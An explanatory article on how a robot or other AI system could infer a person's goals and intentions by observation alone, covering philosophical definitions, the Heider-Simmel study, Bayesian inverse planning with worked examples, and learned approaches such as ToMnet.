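# Inferring a principal's intentions from perception alone, without language

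## What the question means: perception without language, goals, intentions and principals

Inferring a principal's intentions from perception alone means working out what a person wants done by watching them, without using language. An artificial agent, such as a household robot, faces this problem whenever it acts on somebody's behalf and has to rely on what it sees. Psychologists were studying the human version of the problem by the 1940s. Philosophers supplied much of the vocabulary, and researchers in robotics and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values) now work on the machine version.

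Suppose a kitchen robot has a camera but no microphone. It serves Anna, who takes out flour and eggs, then opens and closes one cupboard, then another. A guest stands nearby and touches nothing. Nobody writes anything or uses sign language.

The robot could record which objects moved and in what order. It could guess that Anna is about to bake, since flour and eggs on a counter often precede baking. Her reason for opening the cupboards is harder to infer. She may be looking for sugar that isn't there, checking what she needs to buy, or showing the guest where she keeps things. The guest may even be a neighbour who has come to borrow flour and eggs, in which case nobody will bake in this kitchen today. All of these explanations fit every frame of the video, but they call for different help, and one calls for the robot to keep out of the way.

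The robot is a perception-only system, meaning it learns about a person through cameras or other sensors, without any spoken, signed or written language from that person. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) is a useful guide to what counts as language. It describes a word as a symbol for a category of things, whether someone speaks, writes or signs it. Nods, posture and waves also carry meaning, but "beyond using words". The robot can therefore use Anna's gesture when she points at a cupboard, but if she signs "sugar", she has given it language. Her handwritten shopping list is also language from her. The print on a flour packet is not, because she didn't write it, though a camera system that can read gets a lot of help from it.

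### Three senses of "without language"

That definition concerns only what Anna supplies. People also use "without language" of a system's training and of its inner workings, so the phrase has three senses:

1. The person gives the system no words at the time.
2. The system's training included no text and no labels, meaning names such as "baking" that people attach to images or clips.
3. The system has no language in its own representations or output.

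A system can meet one of these senses of "without language" and fail another. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that takes video from a robot's viewpoint and a written question about the intention of the person in view. One model proposes candidate goals, a second picks the likeliest of the top five, and the answer is a phrase such as "Make coffee". The question can come from Anna or from the robot's own software. If it comes from the software, Anna can stay silent throughout, and the program meets the first sense. It still fails the other two. So does any vision-language model, which is trained on images or video together with text and answers in text. Muting the video removes Anna's words but not what the model learned from text about what people do with flour and eggs.

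Suppose engineers train a network on silent, unlabelled kitchen video to predict what happens next, then connect one of its internal states by hand to a screen that displays the word BAKING. This machine meets the second sense but fails the third. A machine that meets the third but fails the second is just as easy to build. Engineers could train a classifier on clips that people have labelled by goal, discard the names, and connect its numbered outputs directly to the robot's arm. The machine would then contain no words, but its categories for Anna's actions would still come from the labels. A robot that has learnt only by trial and error to halt at the sound of "stop", as a dog might, fails the first sense but meets the other two.

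It can be hard to tell whether a real system infers intentions from perception alone. *HINT-Plan* (Liu, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that infers a person's goal from images taken by a fixed camera, but the model that makes the inference also receives a written task from a user. If the user is someone else, the person on camera has told the robot nothing in words, but if they are the same person, the inference may rely partly on what that person wrote.

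### Goals, intentions, preferences and values

A goal is a state of the world that a person is currently acting to bring about. Anna's might be a cake on the table. Liu and colleagues represent such states as sets of facts, such as "the pie is on the kitchen table", which a planning program can check against the room. But goals nest inside one another. Anna gets the flour out to make batter, and makes batter to have a cake, and an observer who names any of these has named one of her goals.

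An intention is a plan or aim a person is committed to, including one she hasn't yet acted on. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the standard account. His *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) distinguishes intending to do something later from intending to do it now, and argues that a theory should begin with the later kind, because intentions are typically parts of plans that coordinate a person's activities over time. If Anna decides at breakfast to bake at four, she can still have that intention at noon, when the camera shows her reading a newspaper.

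Intending to do something differs from wanting to do it because it involves commitment. Lecture notes from the University of Liverpool reproduce a later passage in which Bratman describes a desire to play basketball as only a potential influence on what he does that afternoon, because it must compete with other desires. Once he intends to play, the matter is settled and he normally stops weighing it. A person's intentions also have to be consistent with each other. If Anna knows her last two eggs are enough for only a cake or an omelette, she can still want both, but she can't rationally intend to make both.

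Someone can try to do a thing without intending to do it, which is a problem for anyone who infers intentions from behaviour. Bratman imagines an ambidextrous person playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target that is hard to hit, and the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. The player knows this, but trying for both is still reasonable because it raises the chance of hitting one. Suppose the player hits the first target through skill, and so hits it intentionally. If that required an intention to hit the first target, then by symmetry the player must also have intended to hit the second. Having both intentions would be irrational, since the player knows that hitting both is impossible, but the player is plainly not irrational. Bratman concludes that a person who does something intentionally must intend something, though not necessarily that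 very thing. A system watching the player through a camera could correctly identify both targets the player is trying to hit, but would be wrong to infer an intention to hit each one.

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned the idea into logic for artificial agents. Their building block is the persistent goal, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate in a form close to this, where *x* is the agent and *p* the state that the agent is after:

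P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = CHOOSE(*x*, LATER *p*) **and** BELIEVE(*x*, not *p*) **and** BEFORE[(BELIEVE(*x*, *p*) or BELIEVE(*x*, never *p*)), not CHOOSE(*x*, LATER *p*)]

Anna has a persistent goal that there be a cake if she has chosen a future with a cake in it, believes there is no cake yet, and won't give up that choice until she believes either that the cake exists or that it never will. To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. Requiring that belief excludes accidents. If Anna's elbow knocks an egg to the floor and it breaks, she didn't believe she was about to break it, even if she had planned to break one.

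Taken literally, the formula describes a stubborn person, whom Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call fanatically committed. The theory also allows commitments that depend on other beliefs and aims, so if Anna is baking only for her guest, she can stop when the guest leaves. The original definition also requires an agent with a persistent goal to believe that its object isn't yet true. Anna therefore could not intentionally crack a second egg straight after the first, because she knows she has just cracked one. Creel and colleagues repair this by tying each action to an expected outcome, which for the second crack is two eggs in the bowl. An observer who sees the motion but doesn't recognize the expected outcome has therefore missed part of the intention.

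A camera could pick up only part of this. When Anna finds nothing in one cupboard and tries the next, she gives some evidence of persistence. But the formula is about when she *would* give up, and most of the situations that would test it never occur on camera. Rahimi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the people in their videos neither deceive nor pursue unattainable goals, which lets them treat goal and intention as interchangeable. That works for a short clip of somebody making coffee, but it doesn't help with intentions formed well in advance, such as Anna's plan at breakfast to make a cake.

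A preference is a ranking of outcomes, which may hold whether or not the person acts on it. Anna may prefer chocolate cake to plain but take out only flour and eggs because there is no chocolate in the house. Preferences and desires can also concern what other people do. *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* (Malle and Knobe, 2001) studied how ordinary speakers distinguish desires from intentions. In a sample of newspaper and magazine sentences, verbs such as "intend" and "plan" referred to the agent's own actions in 98 per cent of cases, against 63 per cent for verbs such as "want" and "hope". Asked to complete a sentence about a woman and her husband fetching their daughter from the airport, 85 per cent of students wrote that she "wanted" him to do it, and 8 per cent that she "intended" him to. These findings are about concepts, not minds, but they matter for a robot because what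 Anna intends for it has to mean what she intends to bring about through it. Merely wishing that somebody would wash up is not an intention, because she hasn't decided to bring it about.

A value is a lasting view of what is worth wanting or doing. It applies across many occasions and can overrule a preference on any of them. Anna may use up the old flour because she hates waste, even though she would rather bake with the new. Writers on AI often use these words without distinguishing them, and often use "values" to mean whatever a system ought to pursue.

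### Principals and alignment

A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from economics and law. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) describes the economic model, in which a principal delegates decisions to an agent who may have different incentives and usually has different information. An information gap alone can lead an agent with exactly the principal's incentives to do what she doesn't want. A robot that relies only on perception necessarily has such a gap, so it can fail Anna even if its only aim is to serve her.

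The legal definition adds consent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), agency arises when a principal "manifests assent" that the agent shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent consents. The agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, based on the principal's manifestations *to the agent*, that she wants it to act that way. Under a further section, reproduced on the teaching site Open Casebook, the agent must give those manifestations any meaning it knows the principal attaches to them, and otherwise interpret them as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context. None of these clauses mentions speech, so a gesture such as beckoning might be enough to manifest assent. But Anna isn't addressing the robot when she takes out eggs, and even if it correctly guesses that she wants to make a cake,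 it does not yet have her permission to start cracking them.

AI developers have borrowed the word "principal". Anthropic lists itself, the operators who build on its interface, and the end users as principals of its model Claude, although who ought to count is disputed. In the kitchen example, Anna is the principal and the guest is a bystander. Alignment here means acting on what the principal intends, which requires more than recognising the goal of her hand movements.

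### Goals seen in moving shapes

People attribute goals even to simple moving shapes. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard cut-outs between exposures. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed the film to three groups of undergraduate women and asked the first group, of 34, only to write down what happened. One woman described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, though she also called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story.

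The experimenters asked the second group, of 36, to interpret the movements as the actions of persons and to answer questions such as why the circle went into the house. Thirty-three said that it wanted protection or was frightened by the fight. Thirty-five described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive" or "bully". They agreed much less on the cause of the fight. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, and 11 attributed the fight to the large triangle's character. The third group, of 44, watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied widely, from a prison escape to a quarrel between parents over a child.

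Heider and Simmel concluded that the movement itself does not reveal the motive, though people often leave this out when they cite the film as proof that we see goals in motion alone. A circle that enters a house may be hiding, chasing or being pushed, and viewers decide which from what happens before, after and nearby. Likewise, Anna's hand on a cupboard door does not by itself show what she intends.

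By design, the experiment also does not measure accuracy. The cardboard shapes had no intentions, so no answer could be correct. The viewers were adults who answered in written English, and a question like "Why did the two triangles fight?" already tells them that the triangles fought. Dartmouth's *Socialness Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2022) reports that people don't always agree on which information is social. Varrier and Finn (2026) found that simple visual features influence what a viewer perceives as social, in a pattern that is stable within each person but differs between people.

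Researchers hold four views on how well a system could infer a principal's intentions from perception alone. The first is that it can compute people's goals by assuming they act sensibly. The second is that it can learn to recognise goals from video, and the third is that people can show it what they want through actions and gestures. The fourth, which Travis LaCroix has defended, is that alignment with a principal requires language. The views differ on whether people and animals without language recognise goals, how well machines recognise goals by sight, whether more observation removes ambiguity about those goals, and whether a visible goal reveals what a principal wants.

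## First view: goals can be worked out by assuming that people act sensibly

People mostly choose actions that get them what they want without much wasted effort, given what they believe. Philosophers call this the principle of rationality, and the first view assumes it. In inverse planning, an observer works out what a sensible person would do for each possible goal, then reasons back from what somebody did to the goal that would make it sensible.

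Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare inferring goals from actions to seeing. A graphics program turns a scene into an image, and vision works backward from the image to the scene. Many scenes could produce the same image, so vision needs assumptions about what scenes are like. Similarly, a planner turns a goal into actions, and an observer works backward from the actions to the goal. Many goals could produce the same actions, so the observer needs assumptions about how people plan.

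The best argument for the view is that it works in places nobody has observed before. Suppose a robot has learnt from recordings that people who open the left-hand cupboard usually go on to bake. If Anna moves her flour to the garage, that association no longer helps. A robot that assumes people act efficiently needs only the flour's current location to work out what someone who wants to bake would do. Baker and colleagues make this point against earlier plan-recognition programs, which needed either a ready-made list of how likely each action was under each goal, or a lot of recorded behaviour from which to estimate one. The first version of their theory, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005), already predicted how an agent would act after its surroundings changed.

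Other fields make the same assumption. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) describes work in AI planning in which behaviour counts as evidence for a goal when it fits a near-optimal plan for reaching it. Even six-month-old infants seem to expect efficient action, according to Liu and Spelke (2017).

### Bayes' rule for goals

The observer starts with a list of candidate goals and gives each one a probability before seeing any behaviour. That probability is the prior. Once the person has acted, the observer updates it with Bayes' rule:

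P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The prior is P(goal). The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is how probable these actions would be if the person had that goal. The posterior, P(goal | actions), is how probable the goal is after the observer sees the actions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". For each goal on the list, the observer multiplies the two terms on the right, then divides the result by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

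The likelihood has to come from a model of how people choose. The usual one is:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(βQ)

Q is the value of taking that action now and then pursuing the goal as well as possible. If only effort matters, Q is minus the total cost of the trip. exp(x) means *e* (about 2.718) to the power *x*, so a better action gets a higher probability, but a worse one never drops to zero. β is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always taking the best action. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, write the same rule with the cost of the plan in place of its value, which puts a minus sign in front of β.

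### A worked example on a grid

Anna starts on a floor of square tiles at (0, 0), where the first number counts tiles east and the second counts tiles north. Object A is at (5, 0) and object B is at (0, 5). She can step east, west, north or south, and each step lowers her utility by 1. The two objects have equal priors, and β = 1.

She steps east. If she wants A, this begins a five-step trip, so Q = −5. Each of the other three steps would have made the trip seven steps long, so their Q = −7. The probability of stepping east is therefore exp(−5) / [exp(−5) + 3 exp(−7)], or about 0.71. If she wants B, north is the five-step choice and east is one of three seven-step choices, so the probability of stepping east is about 0.10. The priors are equal, so they cancel, and the posterior for A is 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.10), or about 0.88.

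She steps east again. The probability of that step is still 0.71 under A, but it has fallen to about 0.06 under B, because north and west would now both bring her closer to B and so take up most of the probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives about 0.51 for A and 0.006 for B, so the posterior for A is now about 0.99.

With β = 0.1, the same walk is much weaker evidence, because a person that erratic often steps the wrong way. The first step raises the probability that Anna wants A only from 0.50 to 0.55. After five steps she is standing on A, and the rule still gives nearly one chance in four that she wants B.

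A third object, C, could be at (8, 0), three tiles beyond A on the same line. Every step east towards A would then also be the best possible step towards C, so each step would be equally probable under either goal.

| Steps east | A, with β = 1 | A, with β = 0.1 | A, with β = 1 and C added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 5 | above 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

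The steps rule out B but cannot distinguish A from C. A higher β doesn't help, since it raises both likelihoods by the same amount. If the observer initially considered A three times as probable as C, that ratio would be unchanged when Anna reached A. The observer could tell the two apart only by what she does there, such as stopping or walking on.

Behaviour can be sensible and still reveal little about its goal. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a cartoon set in a small simulated world from *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009), which had extended inverse planning to social goals such as helping someone or getting in their way. In the cartoon, a robot wants to help a cube of cheese reach a pink tile. The cheese gets there by itself, so the robot sensibly goes to sit on a green tile. An inverse planner could not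 infer from this whether the robot was helpful or indifferent. Chandra and colleagues then had a program search for moves that would make the helping obvious, and it produced a robot that pushes the cheese to its tile and steps back. In one of their studies, viewers of animations made this way were nine times more likely to identify the relationship between the two characters correctly.

### Whether people judge goals this way

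In the 2009 experiments, 16 people watched overhead animations of a small circle moving through a maze with a wall in the way and three places marked A, B and C. The experimenters told them the circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of the letters. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and the viewers chose the most likely goal and rated the others relative to it.

Some of the walls had a gap. When the circle walked round one of these walls instead of going through the gap, people lowered their rating for B, because an alien going to B would have taken the short cut. When the wall was solid, the same path did not lower B's rating. People evidently considered routes that the circle could have taken but didn't, as inverse planning requires.

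Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with three inverse-planning models and a simple rule. In the first model the alien has one fixed goal, in the second it can change its mind, and in the third it can have a subgoal on the way, like someone who posts a letter while walking home. Under the simple rule, the goal is whatever the alien moved towards in its latest move. In a second experiment, again with 16 people, participants saw the whole path and judged what the goal had been at some earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw one or more of an alien's routes and predicted which way it would go from a new starting place. The figures below are correlations with human judgements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

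| Experiment | One fixed goal | Goal can change | Goal with subgoal | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the goal as it happens | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judging an earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predicting a new route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The best model does very well in every experiment, but the simple rule comes close in the first two because the latest move and the whole history suggest the same goal on most paths. They suggest different goals when the last few steps are ambiguous and the earlier ones are not, and in those cases people's judgments were closer to inverse planning. After the circle had gone round a wall with a gap in it, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the simple rule gave the two almost equal scores.

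A bigger problem is that no single model fits best in every experiment. The changing-goal model fits best in two, but it fails to predict new routes because it interprets every detour as a change of mind and so predicts more of them. Baker and colleagues also calculated which kind of goal best explained all the paths in each experiment, and it was the same kind that best matched the viewers' judgements. An observer could therefore use behaviour to choose between kinds of goal, provided that somebody had already specified them.

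These correlations also measure agreement with human viewers. They don't show that either the viewers or the models are right about real people.

### Beliefs as well as goals

The 2009 models assume that the person knows everything about the scene, but Anna may open a cupboard because she wrongly believes the sugar is in it. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*.

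The main example is a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots and three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. He leaves his office, sees the Korean truck and walks past it. He goes round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then turns back and goes to the Korean one. Viewers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was in the far spot. No Mexican truck appears, so no rule based on what he is moving towards could identify it as his goal.

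For a single action, the model's version of Bayes' rule is:

P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

A is the action, D is the student's desires, P inside the brackets is what he sees, and S is the actual situation. B₀ is what he believes at first, B₁ is what he believes after looking, and B is the two together. Read from the right, the formula starts with a prior over his initial beliefs, his desires and the situation. The remaining terms give what he can see from where he stands, how that should change his beliefs, and how likely his action is given those beliefs and desires, using the exp(βQ) rule for the action.

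Sixteen people rated desires and beliefs in 73 such scenes. The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and to nothing for beliefs in a version where the student always knows where the trucks are, and to 0.75 and 0.10 in a version where walking takes no effort. A rule based only on cues from the student's movement matched the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but it scored only 0.62 on desires and needed ten weights fitted to the ratings. The experimenters left five other scenes out of the analysis because the behaviour in them made no sense as a rational plan, so the result covers only behaviour that the theory can explain.

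In the second experiment, the viewers couldn't see the food carts. They knew which food the person preferred and had to work out from the person's path which cart stood where. Baker and colleagues collected ratings of 19 paths from 176 people. The model's correlation with these ratings was again 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement cues. A robot could use the same inference to learn about a room. If Anna looks into a cupboard and then takes the sugar from another one, there was probably no sugar in the first.

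### A reward function in place of a goal

A goal is either reached or not, but people also trade one thing off against another. Anna may want a cake but also want to avoid waking the baby with the mixer. A reward function can represent this trade-off because it gives each state or action a number for how much she wants it. Inferring that function from her behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

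The mathematics hardly changes when we infer a reward function R instead of a goal. Bayes' rule becomes P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R), and Q is now the total reward the person can expect from taking an action and acting well afterwards. A goal is a special case, a reward function that gives 1 to the desired state and 0 to everything else.

Suppose Anna is on the tiled floor again and will fetch only one object. She walks past one that is two steps away to reach another that is five steps away. If each step reduces an object's value to her by 1 and she chooses well, the far object must be worth over 3 more to her than the near one, before counting steps. The next day the far object is nine steps away, the near one is still two steps away, and she takes the near one. The difference must therefore be less than 7. Any pair of values that differ by between 3 and 7 fits what she did. Watching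 her in different situations can narrow the range, though mathematicians have proved that some ambiguities remain however long one watches.

Researchers disagree about how closely inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning are related. In 2009 Baker and colleagues used the names almost interchangeably. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the food-truck model as an extension of inverse reinforcement learning that also recovers beliefs, and mentions a related method in control theory that dates back to 1964. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) makes a sharper distinction, one that matters most when somebody makes a mistake. On its account, inverse planning also models how a person thinks, which observers generally can't recover by learning rewards alone.

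### Reading goals from plans that fail

The exp(βQ) rule allows for slips, but only small ones. Q is the value of taking an action now and then continuing as well as possible, so the modelled person knows the best route from everywhere but occasionally takes a wrong step. Someone who locks herself out because she didn't think about her keys has made a different kind of mistake, since she carried out her plan correctly but stopped planning too early.

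Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built this into the model of the person. She looks ahead only as far as a limited budget allows, heads for the most promising place she has found, and plans again when she gets there or when something unexpected happens. The size of the budget varies at random, and so does the order in which she considers her options. Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, runs this model backwards:

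1. It draws a set of hypotheses from the prior. Each consists of a goal and a plan, which is empty at first, and all have equal weight.
2. When a new observation comes in, it extends each hypothesis by one time step. If the plan already covers this moment, it reads off the next action. If not, it runs the limited planner to get a little more plan.
3. It multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the new observation under it.
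4. When a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, it copies those and drops the weak ones. It can also bring back a goal that it dropped earlier, or revise a plan from about the point where the person departed from it.
5. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by hypotheses with that goal.

The second step saves most of the computation. Older methods compute the best action for every goal from every position before they can start inferring goals, while this method plans only a few moves beyond the actions observed so far.

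One of the test settings is a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and keys that work only once. In one run the agent wants the blue gem. It picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem and opens the first of the doors on the way to the blue one. It should have collected two more keys first, so it can no longer reach the blue gem. The algorithm treats all three gems as possible goals when the agent picks up the key, rules out the red one when the agent passes that door, and infers that the goal is the blue one when the first door on the way to it opens. A planner that looked only a few moves ahead would have made this mistake on the way to the blue gem, so the mistake is good evidence that the agent wants that gem.

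A model that assumes perfect foresight draws the wrong conclusion in such cases. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar run in which the agent locks itself out of reaching the red gem. Human viewers recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened. At that moment, the exp(βQ) model lowered the probability of red and raised that of yellow, because yellow was the only gem the agent could reach without a key. Over 16 runs, the limited planner's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with the judgments of 18 viewers. Alanqary and colleagues also modelled slips of the hand and muddled goals, such as stacking lettered blocks to spell "paer" instead of "pear". When a slip of the hand was the only mistake, the older model did slightly better than theirs.

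Zhi-Xuan and colleagues checked their algorithm's answers against the true goal as well as against human opinion. They compared it with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which had to work out a full set of best actions for each goal. Three quarters of the way through a run in the gem maze, the new algorithm ranked the true goal first 74 per cent of the time. The older method did so 33 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, because its calculation had not finished properly even after about 55 minutes of preparation. The new algorithm needed about three seconds. In a small taxi puzzle, where the older method could finish, the older method was right more often, 92 per cent of the time against 67. Most of these runs came from simulated agents, but five people also played two of the games, and the new algorithm ranked the right goal first 79 and 73 per cent of the time.

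*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) still uses the algorithm, in a game where a player watches someone else to find out which wizard has an amulet. A similar game in the study by Ying and colleagues shows how an observer can use these probabilities to decide when to stop watching. Players could pay a small price to watch another player take one step, or explore for themselves. On one map people watched for 2.86 steps on average, and for 7.0 when the experimenters added two more wizards, which was very close to what the inverse-planning model recommended.

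### Bodies instead of dots

*Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains* (Qian, Kryven and colleagues, 2021) applies this assumption to people reaching for objects, rather than to dots moving through mazes. The researchers filmed two actors reaching for one of 18 objects on a table, using several cameras to reconstruct their skeletons in 3D. They then built a jointed model of each actor in a physics simulator and had it reach for all 18 objects with as little energy as possible. The closer the actor's wrist path was to the simulated path for an object, the more probable that object was as the target. They also had to constrain the simulation to keep the head well above the table, because diving at an object often takes less energy than reaching for it.

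In three experiments, with 80, 30 and 30 people, viewers watched part of a reach and guessed which object the actor was reaching for. The experimenters blurred the actors' faces so that viewers couldn't use their gaze. The body model predicted these guesses slightly better than simple rules that extend the wrist's path in a line or a curve, mainly early in the movement or when a transparent screen stood on the table. The body model can pick out an object behind the screen as soon as the arm starts to rise over it, but the curve rule can't do so until the wrist is past the top. Later in the reach, the simple rules do as well or better. The gain is modest given how much computing the body model needs, though Qian and colleagues think the results understate how well the method can work, because their recordings were noisy and the model couldn't stretch or stand on tiptoe.

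### What somebody has to supply

All of these programs choose from a list of candidate goals that a person has written. A person also has to choose the priors and β, and turn the camera image into objects and positions, so it is unclear how much of the inference is left for the programs to do.

The list of goals is the most serious problem. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so an unlisted goal gets none, however well it fits. If the robot's list for Anna's kitchen contains only cake and omelette, it can give one of them a probability close to 1 even when the eggs are out because a neighbour is borrowing them. Similarly, if C exists on the tiled floor but isn't listed, two steps east give A a probability of 0.99, even though Anna may be on her way to C. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that they used small, fixed sets of goals, although the goals people pursue are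 endless, and Alanqary and colleagues don't address how people come up with candidate goals.

Several methods can produce a list of candidate goals, but none of them guarantees that the right goal is on it. A program can generate candidates from the scene, as the 2009 subgoal model did when it allowed any square of the maze to be a goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a grammar that builds complicated goals out of simple ones. Others have used large pretrained models to help with complex mental states, according to *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*. That may well produce better lists, but if the pretrained model learnt from text, the system's training has involved language. A designer could add an entry for "something else", but would then have to specify how people behave when they want something not on the list.

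The prior matters less when the actions separate the goals, but when they don't, as with A and C, the prior alone decides between them. Most of the experiments made all goals equally likely, which is more suitable in a laboratory than in a kitchen where Anna bakes every Sunday. Defenders can reply that a prior is a strength because it lets the observer use knowledge of the person. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) gives some support for this. In it, a robot has to infer the goals of others while they move around it. In one scenario, fitting the observed behaviour without a prior worked only about as well as using the prior without any inference, and combining the two was safer and more efficient. When the robot acted on its single best guess at an intersection, it was overconfident, and both parties sometimes set off at once and had to brake. Planning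 with the whole range of probabilities worked better.

β is awkward because it can stand in for a missing goal. If Anna takes a detour, she may be careless, or she may have a reason that isn't on the list, and a low β will cover either case. Nor is there a standard value. The best fit in the three 2009 experiments was 2, 0.5 and 5, in very similar mazes, though the models did nearly as well over a fair range around those numbers. A wrong setting can hurt. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their algorithm runs by agents that gave up planning much sooner than it assumed, its accuracy in the gem maze fell from 73 to 53 per cent, partly because such erratic behaviour is hard to read under any setting. One remedy is to learn these numbers for each person, and *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* works out which surroundings would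 reveal them fastest. Another is to replace general noise with a specific reason for it. Some of the models that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes do this by making it costly for a person to pay attention.

β raises the question of whether people are rational enough for this method to work, since many psychology experiments show them choosing badly. The 2017 paper argues that those experiments are mostly about other kinds of decision, and that people may well be efficient at something as old as walking to food. That is plausible when Anna crosses the kitchen, but less so when she decides whether to start a cake at ten at night. Baker and colleagues also allow that people may overestimate each other's rationality. If so, a program could match human observers' judgments perfectly and make the same mistakes about the person.

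The parsed scene gets less attention than it should. The maze programs received positions, walls and goals as numbers, the gem algorithm received statements such as "the agent has the key", and the reaching model received a finished skeleton, so none of them had to find a person in an image. The usual reply is that a separate vision system should do this. Inverse planning can allow for some of that system's mistakes, but not for things the system has no category for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let each reported fact be false with some probability, which handles a vision system that sometimes reports an open door as shut. But if the system can't tell a full sugar tin from an empty one, the planner's input won't include the fact that the tin is empty, so it can't explain why Anna put the tin back and opened the next cupboard.

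## Second view: goals can be learned directly from video

Inverse planning requires people to supply a lot, including the list of goals and the parsed scene. According to the second view, a network could learn all of this from enough video of behaviour, without a built-in model of how people plan.

On this view, a network can learn to infer goals by learning to predict video. Suppose it is trained to predict what happens next in footage of thousands of kitchens. When someone takes out flour and eggs, it will predict better if it internally distinguishes people who are about to bake from people who are lending ingredients to a neighbour. Correcting its prediction errors is enough to push it towards making this distinction, so nobody has to label the difference. The network doesn't need a rationality parameter either, because it can learn from the footage that people forget their keys or open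 the same cupboard twice. Any video of people doing things can serve as training data, and there is a great deal of it.

However, training keeps whatever improves prediction. This may be a representation of the person's goal, or just a simpler cue that usually accompanies the goal, such as which cupboard people open before they bake.

### The Machine Theory of Mind network

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tried this approach with a network they called ToMnet. ("Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others.) ToMnet has three parts:

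1. The character net takes records of what an agent did in earlier episodes, turns each record into a short list of numbers, and adds the lists together: e_char = f(τ₁) + … + f(τₙ), where τ is the record of one episode and f is a learned function.
2. The mental state net takes what the agent has done so far in the current episode, along with e_char, and produces a second list, e_mental.
3. The prediction net takes both lists and the present state of the world. It outputs the probability of each possible next step, the object the agent will end up taking, and the places where it will spend its time.

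Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the three parts together on many agents, then tested the network on agents outside the training set. The trained weights encode what agents generally do and so act as a prior, while e_char encodes what is specific to one agent. Because most of the computing happens during training, the network can then assess a new agent without working out a plan for every possible goal.

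The agents lived on grids of 11 by 11 squares with walls and four coloured objects. Each agent had a favourite object, received a small penalty for every step and planned perfectly, but ToMnet was given neither the preferences nor the planning method. After ToMnet saw one past path by an unfamiliar agent, its predictions for a new maze broadly matched what the agent did. The researchers then gave a fifth of the agents a very large penalty for each step. If an agent had gone a long way to reach an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek that object again from anywhere, but if it had taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take the nearest one again.

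When the researchers restricted e_char to two numbers, they could read an agent's favourite object from them, even if the network had been trained only to predict the next step. This is especially good evidence for the second view because the network had learned to represent the goal without being given a label for it.

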